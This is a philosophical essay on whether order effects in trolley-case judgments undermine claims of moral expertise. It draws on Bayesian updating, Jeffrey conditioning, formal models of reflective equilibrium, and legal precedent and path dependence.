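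None of these experiments asked philosophers to spend months on a case, write an argument, or answer a critic. Such work could well reduce order effects, because somebody writing a paper on Push and Switch will go back and forth between them many times and compare both with other cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that order would sway Thomson or John Martin Fischer, both specialists. But Schwitzgebel points out that most readers of the trolley literature haven't published on it. If their opinions are unstable, passing influences can still affect which arguments the profession accepts.

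Thomson's career also suggests that years of work don't guarantee a correct verdict. She thought hard about Switch both before and after she changed her mind about it, and at least one of her verdicts is mistaken.

Kauppinen doubts that expertise with cases can be tested except by judging other people's judgments oneself, or perhaps by peer review. Fellow specialists can do that, but it is of little help to a committee that wants an expert's verdict because it doesn't trust its own. He also passes on Rini's warning that philosophers who use a thought experiment in its proper context are often defending a theory, so they may be most prone to bias in the conditions that best suit their skills.

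### Deferring to a verdict or relying on an argument

Suppose the hospital's committee asks a philosopher whether to withdraw life support from a patient who left no instructions. The members defer to her if they adopt her answer because it is hers. They can also rely on her but decide for themselves, for example if she tells them that an argument uses "futile" in two senses, or that nobody has asked the family what the patient used to say about such treatment. They could use a language model's advice in either way.

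Order effects directly threaten deference. If the philosopher would have answered differently after discussing another case that morning, her answer by itself gives the members little reason to prefer it to their own. The experiments don't show that long study of the case would have steadied her verdict, though it might have. But the equivocation she identified doesn't depend on what she read beforehand. The word "futile" changes its meaning in the argument, and once she has pointed this out, the members can see it for themselves.

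Her help in finding considerations is less reliable. In 2012 Schwitzgebel suspected that philosophers fit principles to their verdicts after the fact. If he was right, a philosopher who condemns flipping the switch because she read Push first may then look for principles that condemn it and flaws in principles that permit it. The flaws she finds may all be real, and the members may check each one and agree. But they would still have heard a one-sided selection, which her skill would make more persuasive, and they couldn't check arguments she never thought to mention.

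The evidence that philosophers do this is mixed. The effect of order on their endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect didn't replicate, which Kauppinen takes as a sign that philosophers' principles don't simply follow their verdicts. The 2015 experiment also compared people who had read Push with people who had read Drop. The doctrine treats these cases alike, yet 60% of non-philosophers endorsed it after reading Push and 50% after reading Drop. The figures for philosophers were 63% and 57%, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the principle about harming people face to face, however, only the philosophers' answers clearly depended on which case they had read.

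The members can protect themselves to some extent by asking the philosopher for the best arguments against her own verdict, or by consulting a second philosopher who disagrees with her. Peer criticism offers similar protection within the profession. Kauppinen argues that a philosopher who condemns flipping the switch because she encountered Push first will soon have to answer colleagues who did not encounter it first. This safeguard works only if philosophers learned the cases in different orders. If nearly every introductory course teaches Switch before Push, most of her critics will have learned the cases in that order, and they may not notice any influence it has had on them.

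## Whether reflective equilibrium permits verdicts that depend on order

One defence of Ruth appeals to reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their verdicts and principles to fit one another. An earlier verdict can then legitimately change a later one, so judging Push first might give Ruth a good reason to judge Switch more harshly.

### From Goodman to Daniels

Nelson Goodman first proposed the method of reflective equilibrium to explain what justifies rules of inference, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* Goodman thought that people amend a rule of logic if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the same idea to ethics. Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, credits him with introducing the name in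 *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though Rawls had already advocated essentially the same method.

Rawls starts from a person's considered judgments, the moral judgments she makes calmly, confidently and without a personal stake in the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality", so the starting points can include general convictions, such as that nobody may kill an innocent person, as well as verdicts on particular cases such as Push.

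Suppose Daniel initially judges that flipping the switch is permissible and that pushing the man is wrong. He looks for a principle that accounts for both judgments and tries "save the greater number", which fits his verdict on Switch but implies that the push is right. He could keep the principle and give up his verdict on Push. He could instead adopt the Doctrine of the Double Effect and keep both verdicts. Or he could adopt "never kill one person to save others", which fits his verdict on Push but means giving up his verdict on Switch. Whichever principle he chooses may conflict with his verdict on another case, such as a surgeon who could save five patients with one healthy person's organs, and then he has to adjust again. He is in reflective equilibrium when he has nothing left to adjust.

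In 1979 Norman Daniels distinguished narrow equilibrium, in which only verdicts and principles have to fit together, from wide equilibrium, in which they also have to fit with arguments for rival principles and relevant theories about people and society. To reach a wide equilibrium, Daniel would have to consider the evidence that physical contact makes people condemn the push more strongly. If he thinks contact is morally irrelevant, he has some reason to trust his verdict on Push less.

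### What a reader has considered by the time she answers

Ruth has already thought about Push when she judges Switch, while Daniel judges Switch first. The two groups answer the question with different information, though experimenters usually describe them as answering the same question under different conditions. Similarly, a teacher marking a pile of essays marks the first one before she knows what the rest of the class has written, and may want to change the mark later.

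A verdict on Switch depends partly on which principle is correct, and a strong reaction to Push is evidence about that, even though Push contains no information about what happens in Switch. An ideal reasoner would perhaps have thought of every such case before giving any verdict, but human beings haven't, and they are hardly at fault for learning something from a case when they first consider it.

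The phrase "order effect" covers three measurable quantities. The single-case shift is the difference between the ratings a case receives when it is read first and when it is read second. The locked-pair shift is how much order changes the pair of answers when people cannot revise their first answer after reading the second case. The final-answer shift is the difference that remains when everyone has read both cases and can revise both answers. Only the final-answer shift compares people who have the same information and the same chance to use it.

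### A worked example

A reader might be undecided between two principles. Under Principle A, the number of lives at stake determines what is permissible, so it is permissible to kill one person to save five. Under Principle B, it is wrong to kill one person to save others. She gives each principle a probability of 0.5. She then reads the cases, and Switch seems permissible to her while Push seems wrong.

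How much these reactions should affect her belief depends on how likely she would be to have them if each principle were true. Suppose Switch would seem permissible to her with probability 0.8 if A were true and 0.4 if B were. Push would seem wrong to her with probability 0.3 if A were true and 0.9 if B were. By Bayes's theorem, for each reaction she should multiply her probability for each principle by the probability of that reaction under that principle, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

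If she reads only Switch, she gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for B, so her probability for A rises to 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. If she reads only Push, it falls to 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. After both cases, she gets 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18 for B, so her probability for A is 0.12/0.30, or 0.40. It is 0.40 whichever case she reads first, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the products.

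Now suppose she calls an act permissible if she thinks A is more probable than B, and otherwise wrong.

| | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A after one case | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Verdict on the first case | Flipping is permissible | Pushing is wrong |
| Probability of A after both cases | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Verdict on the second case | Pushing is wrong | Flipping is wrong |
| Final verdicts, if she can revise | Both are wrong | Both are wrong |

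If she can't revise her answers, she answers as Daniel did in one order and as Ruth did in the other. Her single-case shift for Switch and her locked-pair shift are then as large as possible, even though she has reasoned perfectly and her final-answer shift is zero. On this account, Daniel's verdict on Switch is the one to question, because he gave it before he had considered Push and should have changed it if he could have gone back.

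The example produces an asymmetry like the one psychologists found. The probability that flipping the switch is wrong rises from 0.33 when Switch comes first to 0.60 when it comes second, while the probability that pushing is wrong falls only from 0.75 to 0.60. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, the average rating likewise rose a good deal for Switch and fell slightly for Push. The example shows that a rational reader could produce this pattern, but not that the respondents were rational, since different starting figures would give different patterns.

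The example also assumes that order doesn't alter the reactions. Suppose instead that Switch seems wrong to her if she judges Push first. Under the same assumptions, that reaction has a probability of 0.2 if A is true and 0.6 if B is. She would then end with a probability of 0.10 for A if she starts with Push, and 0.40 if she starts with Switch. Bayes's theorem doesn't justify this difference, because it takes the reactions as given and provides no way to determine which of them to trust. Whether judging Push first improves or distorts her reaction to Switch depends on the psychological mechanism.

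### How well the example fits philosophers

The reader in the example considers only two principles, and both treat the cases alike. Most philosophers can also consider the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which permits flipping the switch and forbids the push. Suppose the reader gives A, B and the doctrine a probability of one-third each. Under the doctrine, Switch would seem permissible to her with probability 0.8 and Push would seem wrong with probability 0.9.

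Order now matters much less. The probability that flipping the switch is permissible is 0.80 if she has read only Switch and 0.73 if she has also read Push. The probability that pushing is wrong is 0.86 after Push alone and 0.82 after both cases. She gives Daniel's pair of verdicts in either order. So if both are responding rationally to new information, a reader who already takes the doctrine seriously should shift less than one who has never heard of it.

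Philosophers who know the trolley literature have already met Push, so it gives them less new information. If the order effect came mainly from a lack of information, it should have been smaller among them, and smaller in the 2015 reflection condition, which asked people to consider variants of each case. Neither reduction appeared. A defender could reply that knowing about a case is different from having just judged it, and that people told to consider variants might think of ones other than Push. Still, the difference in information excuses lay people more than it excuses specialists.

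The average ratings in the 2015 experiment measure the single-case shift. The equivalency ratings measure the locked-pair shift if respondents could not change their first answer, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman don't say in the paper whether respondents could. If respondents could go back but saw no reason to, the figures are still hard to interpret, because people may not revisit a questionnaire answer unless invited to.

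The question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect comes closest to measuring final answers, because respondents answered it after reading both cases. Philosophers' answers depended on the order of the cases in the 2012 study but not in the larger 2015 study. Non-philosophers in 2015 endorsed the doctrine somewhat more often after starting with Push or Drop than after starting with Switch (58% compared with 51%, p = .045). This is odd, since starting with Push or Drop also made people more likely to rate the two cases the same, and under the doctrine they differ morally. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found a similar result in 2012 and have no explanation for it. Endorsing a principle is different from giving a verdict on a case, so these answers are only indirect evidence about how much order shifts final answers. The shift could be much smaller among philosophers than the equivalency ratings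 suggest.

### Jeffrey conditioning

In the example, the reader is certain how each case seemed to her and reasons from that. Sometimes an experience changes how confident a person is without giving her anything to be certain of. Someone who glimpses a piece of cloth by candlelight may become fairly confident that it is green, but be unable to describe what she saw precisely enough to use it as a premise. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for this situation. If an experience changes the probability of a proposition E to q, the new probability of any other proposition A is

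P_new(A) = P_old(A given E) × q + P_old(A given not-E) × (1 − q).

The experience sets q, and the rule adjusts her other beliefs to match. If q is 1, the rule is the same as ordinary conditioning on E.

With Jeffrey's rule, order can matter. Suppose a reader gives probability 0.4 to both flipping and pushing being permissible, 0.2 to only flipping, and 0.4 to neither. Considering Switch makes her 0.8 confident that flipping is permissible, and considering Push makes her 0.1 confident that pushing is. The table shows her final confidence.

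| | Flipping is permissible | Pushing is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Before either case | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After Switch, then Push | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| After Push, then Switch | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When someone considers two cases in turn, the experience of considering the second sets her confidence about that case. It also changes her confidence about the first, because she connects the two propositions.

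This kind of order dependence doesn't fit what Ruth did, so it doesn't justify her order effect. An experimenter who recorded each answer as the reader gave it would get 0.8 for Switch and 0.1 for Push in both orders, and would find no order effect. Only the reader's final beliefs would differ. Ruth's harsher verdict is on the case she judged last, which Jeffrey's rule leaves unchanged.

Philosophers disagree about whether order dependence is a defect in Jeffrey's rule. Critics find it absurd that two people who have had the same experiences should end up with different beliefs because the experiences came in a different order. In 1978 Hartry Field proposed a remedy that treats each experience as a fixed amount of evidence. The experience multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the person believed beforehand, instead of setting the resulting probability. In the table, Switch raised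 the odds that flipping is permissible from 1.5 to 4, a factor of about 2.7. If each experience always contributes the same factor, the order makes no difference, for the same reason as in the earlier example.

Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that Field's proposal counts a repeated experience as new evidence every time. If one glance at the cloth doubles the odds that it is green, ten identical glances raise even odds to 1,024 to 1, even though the later glances teach the viewer nothing. A philosopher who reread Switch every morning would become almost certain that she may flip the switch. In "Probability Kinematics and Commutativity" (2002), Carl Wagner kept Field's factors but took them to represent what a person learns instead of the raw experience, so a second glance that teaches the viewer nothing has a factor of 1. Two people who learn the same things in different orders then end up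 with the same beliefs.

The factor has to apply to the odds, not the probability. An experience that raises a probability from 0.6 to 0.8 multiplies it by four-thirds, but a person who started at 0.9 can't do the same, because the result would be 1.2. The ratio of a new probability to an old one is called a relevance quotient. Wagner (2021) writes in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"* that Jeffrey himself made a subtle error when he used such quotients to make the order irrelevant. Jeffrey later found the remedy but never discussed it in print.

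Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defends the original rule by denying that the reversed sequences contain the same experiences. In the table, considering Switch raises one reader's credence from 0.60 to 0.80, and raises the credence of the other, who has already considered Push, from 0.40 to 0.80. The experience that produces the larger change is presumably stronger, so we should not expect the two sequences to produce the same final credences.

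Field, Wagner and Lange disagree about how to describe an experience, but none of them holds that order alone is a reason to believe anything. If Ruth and Daniel learned the same things from the two cases, they should end with the same beliefs. If they didn't, judging Push must have changed what Ruth learned from Switch, and she needs some reason to think that the change helped her learn more and didn't just mislead her.

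### Whether equilibrium has one end point

Besides weighing principles against evidence, someone seeking reflective equilibrium has to decide which principles to consider and which verdicts to give up. The order in which she considers the cases could affect those decisions, even if she is free to revise any principle or verdict.

Suppose Daniel starts with Switch and adopts the principle "save the greater number". When Push then seems wrong to him, he adds that one may not use a person as a means. Ruth starts with Push and adopts "never kill one person to save others". When she reaches Switch, flipping the switch seems permissible, but she finds her principle more convincing than that reaction, so she judges it wrong. When they review both cases, neither finds a conflict between their verdicts and their principle. They have read the same cases and had the same chance to revise, but they still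 disagree about Switch.

Whether this can happen in a careful version of the method is partly a mathematical question. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model of it, with trolley cases as an illustration. A topic is a fixed set of sentences connected by valid arguments. A person has a set of commitments, the sentences she accepts, and a theory, a consistent set of principles. The model scores each combination in three respects:

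- account, which is how closely the theory's implications match the commitments;
- systematicity, which is how much the theory implies with how few principles;
- faithfulness, which is how many of the initial commitments the person has kept.

The overall score is a weighted sum of account, systematicity and faithfulness, with weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in the main simulations. The person first chooses the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything. She always stops eventually, because there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments and the score never falls.

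A person who adjusts her theory and her commitments to fit each other may not reach the best combination of the two. Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations from random starting commitments, and 95% of them ended at a combination with the highest possible score. When they varied the weights at random instead, 88% did. In the remaining runs, the person stopped at a combination that she could have improved only by changing her theory and her commitments together.

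There can also be more than one best combination. In one of their cases, a person starts with five commitments and can adopt either of two incompatible principles. Each principle implies three of the commitments, contradicts one and is silent on one. Either principle can give her the highest score, and a random choice between equally good options decides which one she ends up with. Two people who start with the same five commitments and reason equally well could therefore each give up a commitment that the other keeps, and end up contradicting each other.

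This shows that the method can have several stable end points, but not that the order of cases determines which one a person reaches. The person in the model has all her commitments at the start and never judges one case before another. To represent Ruth and Daniel, the model would have to introduce the cases one at a time and let the person adjust her theory in between. Order would then probably matter sometimes, particularly if the model measured her faithfulness against the commitments she had formed by the end of the first case.

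It is harder to guess how often this would matter. Two end points were equally good in that case only because the considerations on each side were exactly balanced. When Beisbart and colleagues replaced one of the five commitments with its opposite, a single best combination remained. The same combination was best for two further sets of starting commitments, one of them inconsistent. In the model, then, people who start with different commitments can reach the same view. But Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled a whole community in a different way and found it surprisingly hard for the members to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though each member was certain to reach one.

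Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on how much weight the method gives to staying faithful to one's initial commitments. If faithfulness were all that mattered, people would never give up a commitment, and every difference between their starting points would survive. If it had no weight, the best combinations of commitments and theory would be the same for everyone who considered the same topic, though people might still fail to reach them or choose differently between equally good ones. Some dependence on the starting point is part of the method's appeal, because without it a person could abandon her firmest moral convictions for the sake of a tidier theory.

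### Reasonable disagreement or a failure to track the truth

One response is that path dependence is harmless where several end points are reasonable. Some able philosophers think Switch and Push are both wrong, some think only Push is wrong, and some think neither is. If the available arguments don't settle the matter, a thoughtful person may hold any of these views, and something has to determine which one she holds, perhaps the order in which her lecturer taught the cases. She needn't give up her view when she learns this, just as she needn't give up a reasonable political opinion when she learns that she would have held a different one if she had grown up elsewhere.

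This defends Ruth against a charge of irrationality, but it does less to show that she is an expert, because moral expertise requires correct verdicts and reasonable people can be wrong. If there is a fact about whether flipping the switch is wrong, either Ruth or Daniel is mistaken, however carefully they reasoned. A method that leads equally careful people to opposite answers, depending on where they started, leads some of them to the wrong answer.

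A defender could avoid this conclusion by denying that there is any moral truth beyond what people reach in reflective equilibrium. Flipping the switch would then be wrong according to Ruth's equilibrium and permissible according to Daniel's, and neither would be mistaken. But this would undermine the claim that philosophers are better judges than other people. A lay person who reached her own equilibrium would be as right as either of them, and a hospital committee that asked a philosopher for her verdict would learn only which verdict fits her other views.

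In "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raise the worry about truth against people who recommend the method and also believe that some moral truths are not of our own making. Someone's considered judgments might include the judgment that morality sometimes requires killing people at random. She could make her other beliefs fit this one without any error in procedure and still end up with an unreasonable view. A defender of the method can reply that such a judgment should never have counted as a starting point. But if only judgments that are already reasonable may count, something other than the method has to make them reasonable.

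Their example concerns bad starting points, not the order of cases, but the same difficulty arises for Ruth. Her verdict on Switch counts as a considered judgment if she gave it calmly and felt sure. To exclude it, Rawls's test would also have to rule out judgments that depend on which case came first, and coherence alone gives no reason to add that requirement. A verdict that depends entirely on order can still fit a person's other beliefs, especially if she chose some of them to fit it.

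A wide equilibrium does offer a reason, because it has to include what a person knows about her own judgment. Once Ruth has read the experiments, she believes that people in her position often judge Switch more harshly because they began with Push. To make her verdict cohere with this belief, she has to explain why starting with Push helped her to see Switch correctly, or else hold the verdict with less confidence. She could also begin again from Switch, as Daniel did, and see whether she reaches the same verdict. If she reaches Daniel's instead, and can find no fault in either route, she may be entitled to go on thinking that flipping the switch is wrong, but she has no ground for thinking that Daniel is the one who made a mistake.

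## Whether reasoning from precedents permits verdicts that depend on order

A court's options depend partly on earlier decisions, so the same disputes might have produced different law if they had arrived in a different order. Lawyers don't usually think this proves that judges are incompetent, and Ruth might ask to be treated the same way. She judged Push before Switch. If her verdict on Push works as a precedent for Switch, she had a reason Daniel lacked to judge Switch more harshly.

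### How an earlier decision binds a later one

In common law countries such as England and the United States, much of the law comes from earlier court decisions, or precedents. Under the doctrine of stare decisis, these decisions limit what later courts may do but leave them some freedom to respond to new circumstances. The philosopher John Horty thinks people reason this way outside the law too. In the introduction to *The Logic of Precedent*, Horty (2025) imagines two parents, Jack and Jo, who have agreed to treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner. Jo lets her stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve and has finished neither his dinner nor his homework, asks Jack if he can stay up to watch television too. Jack refuses because Max hasn't finished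 his homework.

Max can complain that Jo's rule, that children of nine or over may stay up, also covers him. Jack can reply by distinguishing the cases, which means pointing to a relevant difference between them. He narrows the rule to children of nine or over who have done their homework. According to a view that Horty traces to Joseph Raz and A. W. B. Simpson, a later court may change an earlier rule only by narrowing it, and the narrower rule must still support the original decision. "Girls may stay up" would not narrow Jo's rule, because it would let a seven-year-old girl stay up. "Children of nine or over who have finished their dinner may stay up" would not support the original decision, because Emma hadn't finished hers.

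Horty thinks later courts are bound by how an earlier court ranked the reasons before it. He calls this the reason model. Jo ranked Emma's age above her unfinished dinner, so if Max had done his homework and only left his dinner unfinished, Jack would have had to let him stay up. But Jo hadn't ranked anything above unfinished homework, so Jack was free to refuse. Horty also describes a simpler model, the a fortiori model, which ignores the reasons that courts give. In that model, a precedent binds a later court only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one.

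Casuistry, the counterpart in ethics, settles hard moral questions by comparing them with cases whose answers are already clear. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with an American national commission on research with human subjects, whose members often agreed about particular cases while disagreeing about the principles behind them. A casuist begins with a paradigm case, such as an unprovoked killing, where hardly anyone doubts the verdict. She then moves by small steps to less obvious cases, asking each time whether the new circumstances weaken the comparison. Her conclusion about a remote case stands unless further circumstances overturn it.

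Casuists therefore take cases in order of clarity, starting with the clearest. A casuist who is sure about Push and unsure about Switch will reason from Push to Switch even if she read Switch first. Two casuists who find the same cases clear should proceed in the same way, whatever order a questionnaire presents them in.

### Path dependence in the courts

Courts have less choice about order, because they must decide disputes roughly as litigants bring them. In *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), Hathaway describes stare decisis as an explicitly path-dependent process and distinguishes three kinds of path dependence in it. The first is increasing returns, in which each decision makes it more likely that the next will take the same form. The second is evolutionary, in which law changes in bursts but always from what already exists. The third, sequencing, is the closest to an order effect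 between moral cases. When several people choose among competing alternatives one after another, the order of the choices can affect the outcome.

Hathaway argues that courts should consider relaxing stare decisis where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. Bell points out in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the law sometimes departs from an established approach, and that the scope for doing so depends on how many other parts of the law rely on that approach.

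### Two cases in two orders

An example shows how precedent can make order matter. In Case 1, someone borrows a bicycle and crashes it, and the owner sues. The only reason to find for the owner is that the borrower damaged her bicycle. The only reason to find for the borrower is that the owner never mentioned the faulty brakes. Case 2 is the same, except that this borrower crashed while swerving to avoid a child, which is a second reason to find for him. The judge is inclined to find for the borrower in Case 1 and for the owner in Case 2, perhaps because the second borrower was rude to the judge.

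| | Case 1 first | Case 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | For the borrower | For the owner |
| Ranking it establishes | Faulty brakes outweigh the damage | The damage outweighs the faulty brakes and the child together |
| Second decision, if she follows the precedent | For the borrower | For the owner |

If the judge hears Case 1 first and decides that the faulty brakes alone outweighed the damage, the borrower in Case 2, who has a further excuse, must win too. If the judge hears Case 2 first and decides that the damage outweighed both excuses together, the borrower in Case 1, who has only one of them, must lose too. The borrowers can therefore win both cases in one order and lose both in the other, so a campaigner for bicycle owners would want the judge to hear Case 2 first.

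The example fits Horty's reason model. In that model, a court's reason for its decision outranks every reason, or combination of reasons, that the losing side had in that case. A later decision is allowed if it doesn't reverse any established ranking. Finding for the owner in Case 2 after finding for the borrower in Case 1 would rank the damage both below and above the faulty brakes. The judge can't avoid this conflict by distinguishing the cases. The child is a new circumstance, but it helps the borrower, so it can't justify ruling against him.

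Order mattered only because the judge's inclinations conflicted. Suppose she were inclined to find for the owner in Case 1 and for the borrower in Case 2, where he has the better excuse. She could follow both inclinations in either order, provided she based her Case 2 decision on the child. But if she heard Case 2 first and carelessly gave the faulty brakes as her only reason, she would have to find for the borrower in Case 1 as well. So order can also matter when the verdicts are compatible but the reasons given for them are not.

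### When order matters in general

The political philosopher Christian List proved a general version of this point in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002), which appeared as a journal article in 2004. He imagines someone who considers connected propositions one at a time. She accepts each proposition she is inclined to accept unless it conflicts with what she has already accepted, in which case she keeps the earlier decisions and overrules the new inclination. List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule and suggests that following precedent may be an instance of it.

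One of his examples is about compulsory national service. A man is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, and that if they should, national service is unjustifiable. He is also inclined to believe that national service reduces crime among the young, and that if it does, it is justifiable. If he considers freedom first, he rejects national service. If he considers crime first, he accepts it and denies that young people should be free to plan their lives. Every inference he makes is valid, and his inclinations are the same in both orders.

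List proves that a person following this rule can reach contradictory conclusions about a proposition by considering propositions in different orders if and only if her inclinations already conflict over it, meaning that some of the propositions she is inclined to accept imply it while others imply its negation. A milder form of path dependence can occur without conflict. If she accepts P and that P implies Q, but has no inclination about Q, she will accept Q when it comes last and leave it undecided when it comes first.

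Gold and List (2004) use the same model in *Framing as Path Dependence* to explain framing effects. Different presentations of a problem lead a person to consider the relevant propositions in a different order, which changes her decision. On this explanation, an order effect is a symptom of an inconsistency that existed before the experiment. However, the model assumes that her inclinations stay fixed. If judging Push changes how Switch strikes Ruth, or gives her evidence about which principle is correct, her verdict can depend on order without any such inconsistency.

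Path dependence in a court is weaker evidence that anyone reasoned badly, because a group can have conflicting inclinations when none of its members do. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge believes both, a second believes only that there was a valid contract, and a third believes only that the defendant broke whatever agreement there was. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects liability.

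List gives a political example in which such a conflict makes order matter. Three ministers oppose a tax rise. Each supports more spending on two of education, health and defence, and no two ministers support the same pair. They agree that the government can't increase all three without raising taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise, then approve more money for education and health, and have to refuse it for defence. If they vote on spending first, a majority approves each increase, and they have to raise taxes, which they all oppose.

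List proves that no method of combining opinions, including majority voting, can guarantee the same result in every order if it gives every member equal weight, allows any consistent set of opinions and always yields a complete set of decisions. A hospital ethics committee could therefore give verdicts that depend on order even if every member is perfectly rational. Ruth doesn't have this excuse, because she is one person.

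### Push as a precedent for Switch

To treat the boxcar cases as precedents, suppose that saving five people counts in favour of both pushing the heavy man and flipping the switch, that one person's death counts against both, that the use of the man's body and the physical contact count only against pushing, and that nothing counts only against flipping the switch. Pushing is then harder to justify, and on the a fortiori model a first verdict has the following effects.

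| First verdict | What it requires in the other case |
|---|---|
| Pushing is wrong | Nothing about Switch |
| Pushing is permissible | Flipping is permissible |
| Flipping is permissible | Nothing about Push |
| Flipping is wrong | Pushing is wrong |

The top row gives Ruth's verdict on Push. Since flipping the switch is easier to justify, she can distinguish it from Push and call it permissible. She can also call it wrong without contradicting her verdict on Push, but her reason has to come from Switch itself, since the precedent doesn't supply one. Daniel's two verdicts are also consistent with precedent in either order.

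The table rules out only one pair of verdicts, that pushing is permissible and flipping is wrong. By List's result, a person who accepts this table and follows precedent would show an order effect only if she were inclined towards that pair. Such people seem to be rare, since only 2% of respondents in the 2015 experiment rated Switch as the worse case. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some people with this inclination may have changed their second verdict to fit their first, but it would have to be far higher to explain the 21-point rise in equal ratings.

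On the reason model, the result also depends on the reason Ruth gives. If she condemns the push because it uses a man's body, her verdict doesn't affect Switch. If she condemns it because it kills an innocent person, she has ranked the reason against killing one above the reason for saving five, and that ranking also applies to Switch. Wiegmann and colleagues suggested that people who condemn the push may think of this kind of broad rule. Ruth could still narrow the rule, as Jack did. "Do not kill an innocent person, unless the death is only a side effect of saving more people" forbids fewer acts than her original rule but still forbids the push. Precedent requires her to condemn flipping the switch only if she denies that it matters whether the death is a side effect.

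Some people deny that Push and Switch differ morally, because each act kills one person to save five. If such a person is also inclined to condemn the push and approve of flipping the switch, her inclinations conflict, and following precedent will make her verdicts depend on order. She should condemn both acts if she starts with Push and approve of both if she starts with Switch. In the experiments, however, order changes the verdict on Switch a good deal and the verdict on Push hardly at all. Respondents who deny the difference may be giving priority to their firmer verdict, as a casuist would, or they may come to deny it only after condemning the push. Neither is what a court does when it follows whichever decision came first.

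### Reasons that a legal decision creates

Even when a precedent does bind, courts have reasons for following it that Ruth seems to lack. Grant Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) argues that a precedent creates a special type of reason for deciding later cases in a certain way. Later courts must treat the earlier decision as correct. A judge who privately thinks the first borrower should have lost may still have to find for the second.

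This makes sense because a court's decision changes people's situations as well as judging who ought to have won the dispute. Once a court has decided Case 1 for the borrower, owners know that they must mention faulty brakes, and some will arrange their affairs accordingly. The next borrower can complain of unequal treatment if he loses on the same facts. The decision also settles a question that people might otherwise have kept fighting about. *The Path Dependence of the Law*, a commentary on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's famous essay *The Path of the Law*, describes the benefits and drawbacks of such a system. Precedent restrains judges and juries with idiosyncratic preferences and allows people to predict the consequences of what they do. It also makes adjusting to new conditions harder, and may even discourage judges from noticing those conditions, because judges have less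 need to justify a decision when they see nothing new in the case.

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty (2015) likewise explains precedent as a means of social coordination. Each court adds a little to a shared ranking of reasons as cases arise. Jack and Jo have a similar need to coordinate, because if each ignored the other's decisions, Emma and Max would soon learn which parent to ask.

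Nobody relies on Ruth's questionnaire answer about Push, nobody on either track can complain that she has treated him unequally, and her answer doesn't settle the question for anyone else. If she wants her verdicts to be consistent, she can change either one. If thinking about Switch convinces her that she was wrong about Push, she should give up the earlier verdict, and reaching it first is no reason to keep it.

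Legal and moral judges also differ in what they are trying to get right. A precedent helps to determine what the law is. Courts in two countries could start with the same law, hear the bicycle cases in opposite orders and end up with opposite rules, and a judge in each could still state her country's law correctly. Bell says that path dependence assumes there is no ideal solution. Someone who claims to reach correct moral verdicts usually can't defend order-dependent verdicts this way, because flipping the switch doesn't become wrong when Ruth condemns the push.

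### When a moral adviser acquires such reasons

Some moral judges are more like courts than Ruth is. Suppose a hospital follows its ethicist's advice. On Monday she advises that doctors may withdraw life support from an unconscious patient at his family's request. On Thursday a second family makes the same request, and the circumstances match in every relevant respect, but she is inclined to advise against it. If she follows her own precedent, the outcome for both families depends on whose case she heard first.

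A hospital ethicist has some reason to follow an earlier verdict in a similar case. The second family can reasonably ask why the hospital is treating them differently. If the hospital has told patients what to expect, some may have relied on it, for instance in deciding whether to leave written instructions. And if several ethicists share the work, a family's answer shouldn't depend on who is on duty that day. These reasons don't apply to every ethicist who advises many people. If her clients are strangers in different cities who are free to ignore her opinions, she treats nobody unfairly by changing her mind, though she may owe an explanation to anyone who acted on her earlier view.

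These reasons bear on what the hospital should do, but they don't make Monday's advice any more likely to be correct. The ethicist can recommend following it for fairness and still believe it was mistaken, just as a judge can apply a precedent she dislikes. Her earlier verdict may also be useful evidence. *Precedent as Permission*, which argues that precedent chiefly permits judges to follow earlier decisions and needn't bind them, mentions that precedent can be a shortcut to pretty good legal answers. A busy ethicist could use Monday's verdict in the same way, but its reliability depends on how carefully she reached it.

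How strongly an adviser should hold to her earlier verdicts also depends on what is at stake. If she becomes convinced that Monday's advice allowed doctors to wrong a patient gravely, equal treatment is a poor reason to wrong a second one. Hathaway's case for relaxing stare decisis where its drawbacks are serious applies here with at least as much force. An ethicist reviewing her own advice may also have more freedom than a junior court bound by a senior one. Broughton (2019), in *Vertical Precedents in Formal Models of Precedential Constraint*, argues that American law constrains courts differently when the precedent is their own than when it comes from a higher court, and that Horty's model wrongly leaves out this difference.

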